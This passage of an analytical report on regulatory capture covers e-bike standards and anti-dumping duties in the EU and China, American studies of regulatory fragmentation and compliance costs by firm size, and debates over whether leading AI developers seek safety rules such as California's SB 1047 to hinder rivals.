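BikeRadar reported in 2025 that the EU had given the industry until 2027 to redefine e-bike standards. ZIV expects the Commission to revise the limits alongside new rules for personal mobility devices, such as electric scooters. By autumn 2026 the Commission did not appear to have proposed new limits. ZIV was still lobbying in June to keep e-bikes out of type approval, according to *Beibehaltung der rechtlichen Einstufung von Elektrofahrrädern (EPAC) als Fahrräder* (2026), an entry in the German parliament's Lobbyregister.

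The industry's European campaign has moved towards enforcement. CONEBI merged with another association in December 2025 to form European Cycling Industries (2026). Jenkins (2026) reports in the trade magazine BikeBiz that the new body wants the EU to ban kits that remove the speed limit and to police online sales more strictly. The new body has also published a technical benchmark for manufacturers, which includes electronic checks that the motor, controller and battery belong together. These checks make tampering harder, but they could also stop an owner from fitting another company's battery, so regulators who adopt the benchmark would need to decide who can approve replacement parts.

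### Duties that protect openly

European manufacturers have also sought protection from Chinese e-bikes on the grounds of unfair trade rather than safety. According to EUbusiness, their association complained to the European Commission that Chinese companies were selling e-bikes in the EU at unfairly low prices. It said they had sold more than 430,000 in 2016, 40% more than the year before, and probably over 800,000 in 2017. The EU responded with anti-dumping duties, which offset unfairly low prices, and countervailing duties, which offset subsidies. In January 2025, the Commission extended both for another five years (European Commission, 2025).

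The anti-dumping duty can reach 70.1% and the countervailing duty 17.2%. At the top rate, the anti-dumping duty alone would add about €560 to a bike imported for €800.

The companies asked for the duties in their own name, so nobody has to infer intent or action. Harm to the public is the hardest part of a capture charge to prove here. Buyers pay more, but EU law allows such duties only if the Commission finds unfair pricing or subsidies, damage to European producers, and no overriding EU interest against acting. A critic would have to show that those findings were wrong. The purpose of the duties is at least public, and the Commission has to reconsider them when they expire, whereas a technical limit that happened to exclude the same bikes could stay in place indefinitely.

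The duties now threaten some of the European companies they were supposed to help. On October 7, 2026, the EU's General Court ruled that customs officers can treat parts as complete e-bikes even if they arrive in separate shipments. The case concerned a Belgian importer who had brought in parts in 27 shipments, and customs claimed more than €2.9 million. *LEVA-EU Warns Court Ruling puts European e-bike Assembly at Risk* (Jenkins, 2026) reports LEVA-EU's objection that the judgment does not specify which parts count or how far apart the shipments must be. Europe makes too few motors, batteries and frames for its own needs, so honest assemblers have to import many of them. A large company can move its purchasing to another country more easily than a small workshop can.

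### China's two standards

China has the world's largest e-bike market, and most of its e-bikes work like light scooters, with a throttle. A 1999 standard limited them to 20 km/h and 40 kg, but manufacturers widely ignored it. A compulsory 2018 standard, which took effect in April 2019, raised the limits to 25 km/h and 55 kg, capped continuous power at 400 watts, and required working pedals and certification.

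Yadea, the largest manufacturer, grew quickly afterwards. The table combines its reported sales with rough industry estimates of market size. Both sets of figures include electric mopeds and motorcycles, and Yadea's also include some exports.

| Year | Yadea's sales | Chinese market | Approximate share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 5.0 million | 32 million | 16% |
| 2020 | 10.8 million | 48 million | 23% |
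| 2023 | 16.5 million | 55 million | 30% |
| 2024 | 13.0 million | 50 million | 26% |

Industry estimates also put the number of manufacturers at about 2,000 in 2013 and little more than 100 by the end of 2019. Both trends fit entrenchment, because certification costs a small maker more per bike. But the standard was in force for less than nine months of that period, so it cannot explain the whole fall, although some firms may have left in anticipation of it. Yadea's sales had already grown 24% in 2018, and it fought a price war with its main rival, Aima, around 2020. The standard also enlarged the market for every surviving company, since cities gave riders a few years to replace non-compliant bikes.

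Large manufacturers commonly help draft Chinese national standards, which gives them an opportunity for capture. Proving capture would require evidence that they moved the 2018 limits away from the public interest, and market shares cannot provide that evidence.

The 2018 standard did not end battery fires. Chinese fire services counted about 21,000 e-bike fires in 2023, up from about 18,000 in 2022, though the number of e-bikes was growing too. In February 2024, a fire that began among e-bikes parked on the ground floor of a Nanjing apartment block killed 15 people. The government then revised the standard, effective September 2025. The new version limits plastic to 5.5% of a bike's weight, requires more fire-resistant materials and makes the speed limit harder to remove. It also loosens some rules, making pedals optional and allowing bikes with lead-acid batteries to weigh up to 63 kg.

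Yadea, the market leader, lost market share in the year after the fire. Its sales fell by 21% in 2024, faster than the market as a whole, then rose by more than a third in the first half of 2025, when the government was subsidising trade-ins. Both changes came before the revised standard took effect, although uncertainty about it probably made dealers cautious in 2024.

The part of the revision most likely to favour large companies is a requirement that manufacturers have production and testing capacity to match their output. It has a safety purpose, because a company without a proper factory may not build every bike to the certified design. But a workshop that assembles bought-in parts would have to pay for equipment and testing as well as a certificate.

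## What studies across many industries have measured

What happened with toys, websites and e-bikes may not happen in other industries. Economists have looked for general patterns by comparing thousands of American firms over many years. Kalmenovitz, Lowry and Volkova (2025), in *Regulatory Fragmentation*, studied what happens to a firm when several federal agencies regulate the same topic. Other researchers have asked whether compliance costs burden small firms most.

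### Scoring how many agencies a firm answers to

The Federal Register is the daily publication in which American federal agencies print their rules, proposals and notices. Kalmenovitz and colleagues took its text from 1994 to 2019 and used a computer program to sort it into 100 topics, based on which words tend to appear together. For each topic and year, they then worked out what share of the words each agency had written. If agency *a* wrote a share *w*ₐ of the words on topic *i*, the topic's fragmentation is

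*F*ᵢ = 1 − Σₐ *w*ₐ²

The sum includes all agencies. A topic that only one agency covers scores 0, and a topic spread evenly over many agencies scores close to 1. Nuclear materials scored about 0.39 and freedom of information 0.95.

The last step was to run the same program on each company's annual report, to see how much of the report concerned each topic. If topic *i* takes up a share *p*ᵢ of the report, the company's score is

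*F* = Σᵢ *p*ᵢ × *F*ᵢ

Suppose a company's report is 60% about medical devices and 40% about privacy. One agency writes 90% of the government's words on devices and another writes 10%, so that topic scores 1 − (0.81 + 0.01) = 0.18. Four agencies each write a quarter of the words on privacy, so that topic scores 1 − 4 × 0.0625 = 0.75. The company's score is 0.6 × 0.18 + 0.4 × 0.75, or about 0.41. If the two device agencies each wrote half the words on devices, the company's score would rise to 0.60 without any change in its business.

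The score would also rise if the company simply wrote more about privacy. Kalmenovitz and colleagues therefore repeated their tests without firms that had changed industry, added or dropped a line of business, or grown or shrunk sharply.

Real companies score higher than the invented one, because they deal with many topics and most topics involve several agencies. Long-run averages ranged from about 0.73 to 0.87, with banks near the top and hospital companies at the bottom. Hospitals are heavily regulated, but much of that regulation comes from the states, and the score doesn't include state regulation.

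### What happened to firms with more regulators

The published results cover 60,573 company-years. When a firm's score rose, its overheads tended to be higher the following year, and its productivity, profits and growth tended to be lower. Fewer new firms entered its industry, and small firms became more likely to leave.

The working paper, Kalmenovitz, Lowry and Volkova (2022), gives the size of most of these effects for a rise of one standard deviation, a measure of spread. That rise is about 0.027, enough to move a typical firm past roughly a third of the others. The averages in the table combine the paper's figures for five equal-sized groups of firms.

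| Outcome in the following year | Sample average | Change after a one-standard-deviation rise |
|---|---|---|
| Overheads as a share of assets | 27% | about 1 percentage point higher |
| Productivity | not comparable | lower by 3.2% of a standard deviation |
| Sales growth | 11.2% | 4.2 percentage points lower |
| Asset growth | 11.5% | 5.7 percentage points lower |

The working paper measures growth in percentage points, so sales growing "4.2% slower" means that growth would fall from 11.2% to about 7%, not to 10.7%. The estimated effect is −147 percentage points for each full unit of fragmentation, or about −4 points for an increase of 0.027. That is a very large effect for a modest change in who regulates a firm. The productivity effect is small by comparison, and it is only weakly significant in the strictest version of the test.

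The growth effect may not be that large. Average sales growth was 12.9% in the fifth of firms with the lowest fragmentation and 9.5% in the fifth with the highest. The two groups' fragmentation scores differ by about three standard deviations, so the estimate would predict a gap of roughly 12 percentage points instead of 3.4. The two comparisons can legitimately differ, because the estimate compares each firm with itself over time and adjusts for its size, profits and other traits, but the result clearly depends on those adjustments. When Kalmenovitz and colleagues left out firms whose assets had changed by more than 20% in a year, the estimated effect on sales growth shrank by over 40%. Some shrinkage is natural, since this removes the fastest-growing and fastest-shrinking firms, and the effect remained statistically significant.

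The study is observational, meaning that agencies were not assigned to firms at random. Trouble in an industry may both attract several regulators and slow its growth. Kalmenovitz and colleagues compared firms within the same industry and year, which accounts for industry-wide trouble but not for trouble at a single firm. For the published version, they also matched firms to topics at random 1,000 times to check that the method alone did not produce their results.

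The sample consists of companies listed on American stock markets. A one-standard-deviation increase in fragmentation was associated with 0.67 fewer newly listed competitors, but this figure excludes start-ups that never list their shares and workshops like the wooden toy maker.

Fragmentation may also make capture harder. For each standard deviation increase in their fragmentation score, firms spent roughly $160,000 to $180,000 less a year on lobbying. Kalmenovitz and colleagues suggest that lobbying is less worthwhile when a firm cannot tell which agency matters most. A bank that wants a weaker rule may have to persuade several agencies, whereas the railroads Stigler studied had to persuade one legislature in each state.

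Agencies also have their own reasons to expand into areas that other agencies regulate. Kalmenovitz and colleagues found that federal employees were more likely to be promoted when their agency expanded into topics outside its core expertise.

### Inconsistent rules cost more than duplicate ones

If two agencies each require a company to file a form about pollution, they have duplicated a requirement. If one requires metric units and the other imperial, the requirements are also inconsistent. Inconsistent requirements do not always conflict, because a company can comply with both by calculating the figures twice, but it cannot reuse its work.

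Kalmenovitz and colleagues could not read every rule for contradictions, so they looked at how often agencies write documents together. Nearly 80% of documents have only one agency as author. Agencies that draft a rule jointly are unlikely to contradict each other, so if inconsistency is the main problem, fragmentation should do less harm on topics where joint documents are common.

Regulatory fragmentation did less harm on several measures to firms that dealt mainly with topics on which agencies cooperated. For these firms, the effect on overheads was about a fifth weaker, the effect on asset growth a third weaker, and the effect on profitability nearly half as strong. Productivity and sales growth showed no clear difference. Most of the harm to overheads and asset growth remained even where agencies cooperated, so duplication seems to be costly too.

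The test is indirect. A joint rule may replace two forms with one, so part of the improvement may come from less duplication. Agencies may also choose to cooperate on topics where they already agree. But the finding fits the first section's example of ten jurisdictions, where only conflicting rules multiplied the full cost.

*The Effects of Regulatory Fragmentation on Takeover Targets* reports that fragmentation also deters takeovers, partly because buyers find a firm with many regulators harder to value. Fewer takeovers could hurt competition, because founders have a harder time selling their companies, or help it, because large firms buy fewer potential rivals.

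### Firms with about 500 employees spend the largest share

In *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States*, Trebbi, Zhang and Simkovic (2023) measured the share of each firm's wage bill spent on compliance work. They found that the smallest firms did not spend the largest share, which they would if compliance costs were entirely fixed.

Trebbi and colleagues used a government survey of about 1.2 million workplaces from 2002 to 2014, which records how many people work in each occupation and what they earn. A second government database describes the work of each occupation in 19,636 short task statements. Trebbi and colleagues identified 829 of these as related to regulation and estimated what share of each occupation's work they represent. The share for compliance officers was 34.3%, because they also do other work. By this measure, a firm that pays $80,000 to one compliance officer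 and $1.92 million to staff who do no compliance work spends about $27,400 on compliance, or 1.4% of its wages.

The average firm spent 1.34% under the strictest definition and 3.33% under a broad one that includes tax paperwork. The share was lowest in the smallest firms, peaked in firms with around 500 employees and then fell. At the peak, it was about 47% higher than in the smallest firms and 18% higher than in the largest.

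Fixed costs would explain the fall above 500 employees. Large firms hire specialists, who handle the rules more efficiently than a manager doing it part-time. The specialists' share of compliance spending was nearly three times as high in firms with 5,000 employees as in firms with 50.

Exemptions explain most of the rise below 500 employees. Many American rules start to apply, or become stricter, as a firm grows. For example, small community banks are exempt from some banking rules, and very small employers from some labour laws. Another possible explanation is that inspectors overlook small firms, which then ignore the rules. To separate the two, Trebbi and colleagues looked at how spending on each task changed after agencies added requirements and after they hired more enforcement staff. Tasks on which spending responded to new requirements accounted for about 97% of the gap between the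 smallest firms and those at the peak. Spending on tasks where it responded to enforcement hardly varied with firm size. The split is approximate, because about a third of the tasks fitted neither group clearly and were counted half towards each.

Small firms' average regulatory burden is low partly because legislators have so often exempted them. A rule without an exemption still weighs most on small firms, as toy testing did. The firms in the worst position have just outgrown the exemptions but are too small to employ specialists, like a toy maker just over the small-batch limit. A commentary in Fortune (2024) draws the same conclusion and suggests targeted tax relief for mid-sized firms. Any law with a revenue threshold, including the American laws on frontier AI, can create a similar problem for firms just above it.

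The study also leaves out some of the costs that matter most to small firms. It counts staff time, and an extended version adds equipment, but neither version includes payments to outside lawyers or laboratories, such as the doll importer's $2,350 laboratory fee. Trebbi and colleagues cite industry surveys in which outside advisers made up only 2.8% of compliance costs in finance and 8.7% in manufacturing, but those are averages for whole sectors, and a firm with six employees is more likely to hire outside help than to have its own specialist. The study also can't measure costs for firms that closed, or never opened, because of a rule, since they have no wage bill.

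Differences within occupations do not seem to explain the pattern. In 14 million job advertisements from 2010 to 2014, mid-sized firms asked for more regulatory skills than small or large firms did for the same occupation, and the demand was highest at firms with around 800 employees.

### Do rules help large firms grow at the expense of small ones?

Singla (2023), in *Regulatory Costs and Market Power*, came closer to the traditional view. American agencies have to estimate what a major rule will cost and state whether it applies to small firms. Singla used machine learning to extract these estimates for rules issued between 1970 and 2018, mainly on the environment and workplace safety. The cost averaged $9,093 per employee in small firms and $5,246 in large ones.

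Singla then compared small and large firms in the same industry, state and year. When an industry's regulatory costs doubled, employment fell by 1.5% in its small firms and rose by 1.4% in its large ones. Firms with fewer than 100 employees generally did worse, and those with more than 1,000 did better. Rules that agencies proposed but never adopted had no such effect on concentration, which makes it less likely that another industry trend explains the effect.

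Singla's dollar figures are hard to reconcile with those of Trebbi and colleagues. The average wage in Trebbi and colleagues' sample was about $43,700, so $9,093 would be about a fifth of it, but by their broad measure, compliance costs only 3.33% of wages. Part of the gap arises because Singla includes machinery such as waste treatment systems. Singla also adds up forecasts that agencies made before their rules took effect, some of them decades ago, whereas Trebbi and colleagues estimate what firms are spending now. Those forecasts can be wrong, and firms often find cheaper ways to comply.

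The two studies' findings on firm size conflict less than they seem to. A company with 300 employees is close to the size at which Trebbi and colleagues found that costs peak, but it is small by many American definitions. Singla also reports that small firms faced lower costs than large ones until about the early 2000s, and higher costs only after that.

Singla estimates that regulation explains 31% to 37% of the rise in market power, measured by industry concentration and by how far firms' prices exceed their costs. To get this figure, Singla multiplied the measured effect of higher costs by the growth in costs over the period, then divided by the actual rise in market power. This method relies on the strong assumption that an effect found by comparing firms within an industry also holds for the whole economy over nearly fifty years, so the estimate is much less certain than the finding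 that small firms lost ground.

Regulation plays a smaller role in a narrower estimate. In work summarised by Columbia Business School, researchers estimated the cost of regulation from how firms cluster just below size thresholds. They put it at 4.3% of market value for a typical listed company. These costs explain only about 7.3% of the decline in American companies going public. Private funding, which lets firms grow without listing, explains more. The two estimates measure different things, but the second is a reason not to blame regulation for every decline in competition.

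Singla's evidence on lobbying bears more directly on capture. In their public comments on proposed rules, large firms opposed regulation in general but supported rules that hurt small firms. Salop and Scheffman's theory of raising rivals' costs predicts this behaviour, which is also some of the evidence of industry action that Carpenter and Moss ask for. The evidence does not show that the comments changed the final rules, or that those rules served the public badly. A large firm may support a rule because it already follows good practice and its smaller rivals do not.

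In *Regulation, entrepreneurship, and firm size*, Chambers, McLaughlin and Richards (2022) measured regulation by counting restrictive words such as "shall" and "must" in federal rules and matching them to industries. When an industry's restrictions rose by 10%, the number of firms fell by 0.5% among both small and large firms, but employment fell only in small firms, by 0.6%. In an industry where 1,000 small firms employ 20,000 people, a 10% rise would mean five fewer small firms and 120 fewer jobs in them.

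In an earlier working paper on the same research, which the free-market Mercatus Center released, Chambers and colleagues found that only small firms declined in number. The published version has a weaker result, which supports the claim that small firms lose jobs but not that they are the only ones to disappear. Results in this field vary with the method. Chambers, McLaughlin and Sherouse (2020), in *Regulation, Entrepreneurship, and Dynamism*, note that some researchers find fewer start-ups where regulation has grown and others find no significant link.

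One weakness of measuring regulation by counting words is that deregulation can also add words. In 2005 Congress exempted oil and gas producers from some environmental rules. Trebbi and colleagues found that the industry's compliance spending then fell while the word count rose.

None of these four research teams set out to measure the harm that regulation prevents, so their results cannot show whether a rule was worth its cost. In oil and gas, for example, compliance spending rose again after the Deepwater Horizon spill of 2010, when the government imposed stricter rules on offshore drilling. In a study of compliance costs, the years before the spill look better than the years after it, because the study leaves out the damage from the spill and any later accidents that the new rules prevented. The GDPR studies had the same difficulty, because it is easier to count lost apps than to measure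 gains in privacy.

### What it costs to operate in several states

Kalmenovitz and colleagues studied several agencies within one government. For companies that face different laws in different states, the best evidence comes from a further test by Trebbi and colleagues, which compared single-state and multi-state firms with the same number of employees. The multi-state firms spent a larger share of their wages on compliance, which Trebbi and colleagues attribute to the complexity of following several states' rules. In both groups, that share still peaked among mid-sized firms.

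This difference may overstate the burden of inconsistent state laws. The two groups may differ in other ways, because banks, insurers and transport companies often operate in many states and would face heavy regulation even in one. Some of the extra work would also remain if all fifty states had the same law, since a company might still have to register and file reports in each.

Trebbi and colleagues estimate that American businesses spent between $79 billion and $239 billion on compliance staff in 2014, depending on the definition, or up to $289 billion with equipment. These totals set a rough upper limit on the cost of inconsistent state laws, because they cover federal, state and local rules together. If operating in several states raised a firm's compliance share from 1.5% to 1.8% of wages on the strict definition, a firm with a $20 million wage bill would pay an extra $60,000 a year.

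The state a workplace was in explained, by itself, only 0.1% of the variation in compliance spending between workplaces, compared with 36% for its industry. Inconsistency between states could still be expensive, because two states can have equally costly rules that no single product satisfies.

These figures exclude other costs of inconsistent state rules, such as the cost of redesigning a product for one state or the sales a company loses by staying out of it. A small company that stays in its home state to avoid a second set of rules appears in the data as a single-state firm with low compliance costs.

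## AI: are large developers using safety rules against rivals?

Many people in the technology industry believe that the leading AI developers promote safety rules in order to hold back competitors. R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, sets out much of the argument, which has four steps:

1. Large developers ask for safety rules.
2. The rules carry fixed compliance costs.
3. Smaller rivals cannot bear those costs, and neither can developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.
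4. The rules therefore serve the large developers.

R Street casts safety campaigners as the Baptists in Yandle's theory, whose sincere alarm gives companies a respectable reason to lobby. On its own, the fourth step is a claim of entrenchment, which is weaker than a claim of capture.

### Altman's call for licences in 2023

On May 16, 2023, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told a Senate subcommittee that Congress should create an agency to license the most capable AI models and withdraw the licence of any company that broke its safety standards. Stigler expected a strong industry to ask for control over entry, so Altman's proposal is the clearest evidence for the first step. But Altman also wanted to spare small companies and open-source projects, and OpenAI wrote that month that models below a significant level of capability should not need a licence.

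Marc Andreessen, whose firm Andreessen Horowitz invests in AI start-ups, replied in the June 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*. He used Yandle's terms to describe AI chief executives as bootleggers, who would profit if regulation sheltered a few approved suppliers from start-ups and open-source software. That October Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the Google Brain research team who now invests in start-ups, said some large companies were spreading fear of human extinction because they would rather not compete with open-source models. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic of attempting regulatory capture.

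These critics also had something to gain. Meta gave its models away, and start-ups often build on free models. For this reason, *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) questions the sincerity of some accusations of capture. Platformer's *The case for a little AI regulation*, written during that autumn's AI Safety Summit in Britain, pointed out that some challengers to the leading companies were asking for government intervention too.

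Congress never created the licence. Meanwhile, OpenAI had lobbied to soften the EU's AI Act, and in May 2025 Altman told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before a release would be disastrous. If OpenAI had wanted a licence for protection from rivals, it would have had reason to keep asking for one, though it may have stopped because it expected a new administration to refuse.

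### Who supported California's SB 1047

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have covered only AI models whose training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and cost more than $100 million. Developers would have needed a written safety plan, a yearly outside audit and the ability to shut down the copies they controlled. The state could have sued a developer whose carelessness led to mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage.

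OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, which leading developers should have welcomed if they wanted strict rules to keep rivals out. AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation* describes large parts of the industry fighting even this narrow bill "with all their might".

Anthropic first asked legislators to weaken the bill, including by dropping the state's power to penalise a developer before any harm had occurred. After legislators made many of the changes it wanted, Anthropic wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but that it was not certain. The other main backer among developers was Elon Musk, whose new company xAI was then catching up with the leaders. Andreessen Horowitz opposed the bill on behalf of start-ups, few of which would have come near the threshold, although many built on models that would have.

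Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. One of his objections was that it covered only the largest models and might give the public a false sense of security, since smaller models could be just as dangerous. This is nearly the opposite of the complaint that safety rules burden small developers.

Companies can support regulation in general while opposing each bill that would introduce it. Wei and colleagues cite reports that many AI companies back regulation in public but are much less supportive in private. Altman's testimony therefore shows what OpenAI said it wanted, but when a state was about to act, the company opposed the bill, SB 1047, in a letter.

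### Sacks's accusation against Anthropic

In October 2025 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, published an essay that called AI "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine" (404 Media, *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke*). David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's AI adviser, responded that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He also said it was "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*).

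Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied a week later that damaging start-ups would make no sense because they were among the company's most important customers. He also pointed out that the California law Anthropic had supported that year puts the main duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

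The threshold is a good answer to the concern about start-ups. The main duties fall on Anthropic and rivals such as OpenAI, Google and Meta, most of which are richer than Anthropic. Publishing a safety plan is a fixed cost that these rivals can easily afford. It would help Anthropic only if it drove a rival out of the market or delayed that rival's products.

A subtler version of the charge is still plausible. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that large companies may want the law to require what they already do, because this costs them little and forces competitors to do the same. Anthropic had published a safety policy in 2023, so a law requiring one would have cost it less than a company that had none. But the public might need the same law. To prove capture, Sacks would have to show that the rules left the public worse off and that Anthropic had sought the cost advantage,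 and his posts offered no evidence of either.

### What a rule would cost a smaller rival

Almost any safety rule has some fixed cost, so the second step is sound. How much that cost matters depends on what a competitor already spends. Suppose the plan, audit and staff required by a law like SB 1047 cost $2 million a year. That is 2% of the training cost for a developer whose only large model cost $100 million to train, and 0.2% for one that spends $1 billion. The smaller developer's share is ten times larger, but 2% is unlikely to decide whether it enters the market. A start-up that trains a $5 million model would pay nothing, because the law would not cover it. An economist at an American think tank told Wei and colleagues that worries about regulatory barriers to entry do not apply when a training run costs billions.

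A licence could do more harm, because the applicant has to wait for approval and officials could refuse it. If approval took six months, a start-up that spends $5 million a month and has nothing else to sell would need $30 million to survive the delay, while an established company could keep selling its previous model. No American statute requires such a licence, although in 2026 the federal government began to control some releases of the most capable models.

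Open-weight developers may be unable to comply with some safety rules however much they spend, because they cannot recall published copies of a model or monitor how people use them. A rule that held a developer responsible for every copy would in effect ban open release. SB 1047's final text avoided the worst of this problem by limiting its shutdown requirement to copies the developer controlled. The developer still had to take reasonable care to prevent dangerous modifications by others, unless those others had spent more than $10 million retraining the model.

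Some open-weight developers are large, including Meta, which was the best known in the United States. Companies can also lobby for exemptions for open models. The AI Alliance, a coalition whose members include Meta and IBM, asked for exceptions throughout SB 1047, according to *Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025). Yew and Judge note that companies use the word "open" loosely, so a company might claim an exemption without disclosing what real openness involves, such as its training data.

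The usual answer to the third step is a threshold. SB 1047 set thresholds for both computing and cost, which was better for small firms than a limit on computing alone. At the chip prices assumed earlier for the EU's threshold, a training run of 10²⁶ operations would cost about $140 million. If computing prices halved, the same run would cost $70 million and the bill would no longer apply. The dollar limit would therefore have prevented the problem Ball warned of with fixed computing thresholds.

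The drawback of a cost threshold is that a cheap model may still be dangerous. Mondaq's *The AI Safety Executive Order That Wasn't* points out that such a threshold can miss cheaper models that are still capable. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported spending under $6 million on computing for the final training run of the model beneath R1, which it released in January 2025. Carnegie Endowment (2025) proposes a law that covers large developers as companies, regardless of the size or use of each model. Small companies would stay exempt however cheap computing became, but so would even their most dangerous models.

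There is no evidence so far that anyone has been shut out. R Street reports that leadership in AI has alternated between five or six companies, with about ten more close behind, and that prices adjusted for quality have fallen by about 80% since 2023. R Street sees this competition as a motive for incumbents to seek protection. The competition also suggests that they had not obtained any, at least not through safety rules.

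### Where the money has gone

Large developers also spend heavily on lobbying. The number of lobbyists in Washington working on AI rose by 120% between 2022 and 2023, and industry had hired 85% of them, according to figures cited by Wei and colleagues. Federal disclosures show that OpenAI's lobbying spending rose from $260,000 in 2023 to $1.76 million in 2024, and Anthropic's from $280,000 to $720,000. Meta spent about $24 million in 2024. These totals cover every subject a company lobbies on and don't show whether it wanted a rule made stricter or weaker.

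Campaign money is easier to interpret. In August 2025 Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and other donors launched Leading the Future, a super PAC (a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums if it works independently of candidates). It opposes state-by-state AI regulation and said it had raised $125 million by the end of the year. Its first announced target was Alex Bores, a sponsor of New York's law on frontier AI. Meta set up its own super PACs. On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

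Anthropic's gift was less than a sixth of what Leading the Future had raised, though Leading the Future's money came from many donors. These early donations fit Carpenter and Moss's expectation that firms unite most easily behind lighter rules. AI companies are also split, so it is misleading to speak of what "the AI industry" wants from safety law.

### Capture through weak rules

Researchers who study capture in AI policy mostly worry about companies blocking or weakening rules. Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 experts in January and February 2024, including congressional staff, academics and people at think tanks. They did not approach anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose AI. Most of the experts feared that industry influence would lead to weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using policy against competitors, and two of them doubted that this concern applied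 to AI.

One of the two reasoned that developers had no market to protect because their products were not yet commercially successful. That was a fair point in early 2024, but it is weaker now that the leading companies have large revenues. The other pointed to the billion-dollar training runs.

The experts also picked out the most important channels of influence.

| Channel | Interviews, out of 17 | What it involves |
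|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Deciding which questions officials discuss, for example by framing regulation as losing a race with China |
| Advocacy | 13 | Private meetings, dinners and briefings |
| Academic capture | 10 | Funding university laboratories that depend on industry's computers |
| Information management | 9 | Withholding facts such as what a model was trained on |
| Status | 7 | Officials' deference to famous executives and engineers |
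| Media capture | 7 | Influence over press coverage |

Donations came up in only four of the interviews, which took place before the super PACs existed. Most of the experts did not think companies had already captured American AI policy, and Wei and colleagues warn against concluding that they had. The opinions of 17 people show where informed observers were looking for capture but do not establish that it had happened.

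In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) reach a much harsher conclusion. They sorted the ways companies can influence regulation into 27 mechanisms, from lobbying and bribery to sponsoring conferences, and looked for them in 100 news articles. Members of a private discussion forum had collected 25 of the articles. The other 75 were Reuters articles from periods around the final EU negotiations on the AI Act and three international AI summits. Two researchers read each article, compared their findings and agreed on 249 instances of these mechanisms.

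The largest group of mechanisms involved shaping public debate or the production of knowledge. The second largest involved evading the law, mainly by disregarding copyright, privacy, labour and antitrust laws or interpreting them contentiously. About half the articles contained an argument that Birhane and colleagues regard as a justification for capture. The most frequent were that regulation stifles innovation (16 articles), is red tape (15) and threatens the national interest. If large developers were using safety rules against rivals, one would expect some of these arguments to be for stricter rules, but none of the 11 that Birhane and colleagues describe is.

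The counts are uncertain. Before discussing the articles, the two readers chose exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 of the 100 and had no mechanism in common for 35. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the forum's articles but in 3% of those from Reuters, so the counts depend heavily on which articles were chosen. Some of the mechanisms, such as breaking copyright law, are also not capture in the ordinary sense, because they do not in themselves influence a regulator.

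Another of the 11 arguments, found in 7 articles, is that rules are unclear or fragmented. Companies use this complaint to resist regulation, but it is sometimes true, as it was for Australian bicycle importers. Birhane and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure how much capture occurs or whether any mechanism changed a law, but they want policymakers to treat capture as an emergency. Ericson, Carli and colleagues (2025) go further in *AI Policy for Whom?* and call for an openly anti-capitalist AI policy.

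Yew and Judge examine how safety research can hold off regulation. Companies present their tests of dangerous abilities as rigorous enough to support voluntary promises, such as adding safeguards once a model reaches a certain level of ability. But they also describe the science of testing as too immature to support binding law. In his 2024 letter on SB 1047, Amodei called this immaturity "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early", and OpenAI had made a similar point to the US government in 2023. Developers then fund more research on testing, which makes the voluntary system look more credible while legislators wait.

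Yew and Judge do not argue that the tests are useless or that the companies are insincere. The science may have been immature, in which case detailed requirements could have locked in bad tests. But Sacks accuses Anthropic of stirring up fear to get strict laws, which is hard to reconcile with Yew and Judge's use of the company as an example of safety language that keeps laws weak. The SB 1047 letters partly support both accounts, because Anthropic asked for a lighter bill and then gave the bill cautious support.

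### What companies tell regulators in writing

One theory of capture is that companies overwhelm officials with technical material that nobody else can match. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) tested part of this theory in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*. They collected public comments sent to ten American federal agencies on 40 proposed rules and requests for information about AI. After removing short submissions and mass mailings, they used language models to extract the sources cited in each of the remaining 2,664 comments.

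A business comment of typical length cited about four sources, while one of the same length from a university or a civil society group cited more than nine. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate of businesses, which relied mostly on websites. Businesses' own work made up about 16% of the research they cited, compared with 40% for universities, but businesses' own papers were more often unreviewed preprints.

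Tran and colleagues conclude that public comments alone give little support to the idea of capture by information. The test is narrow, because their business category includes all kinds of companies, and a company with access to officials may not bother to write a well-documented letter. Trade associations, which speak for many of the same businesses, cited legal sources at more than three times the rate that businesses did. The researchers also did not track whether agencies followed anyone's advice. Still, the study weakens the claim that regulators hear technical evidence only from industry.

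### Is AI safety unusually easy to capture?

Thomas Metcalf argues in *AI safety and regulatory capture* (2025) that AI safety regulation is prone to capture. Dickinson takes three reasons from the paper: the technology changes quickly, companies know far more about it than regulators do, and a few companies hold most of the resources. Policymakers who recognise their own ignorance ask for help from the people with the most to gain. According to Longterm Wiki's summary of the paper, *analysis in AI & Society*, Metcalf reviews several proposed remedies and finds them inadequate.

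All three features make regulators easier to influence, but they do not determine the direction of that influence. A company that knows more than its regulator can use that knowledge to obtain rules that hinder rivals, or to persuade the regulator that no rule is needed. Ball observes that technology companies have rarely lobbied for barriers to competition in recent decades, and sees a different danger, that other groups could capture a central AI regulator. Teachers, doctors, lawyers and media companies may all feel threatened by AI, and each group could press the regulator to protect it at AI developers' expense.

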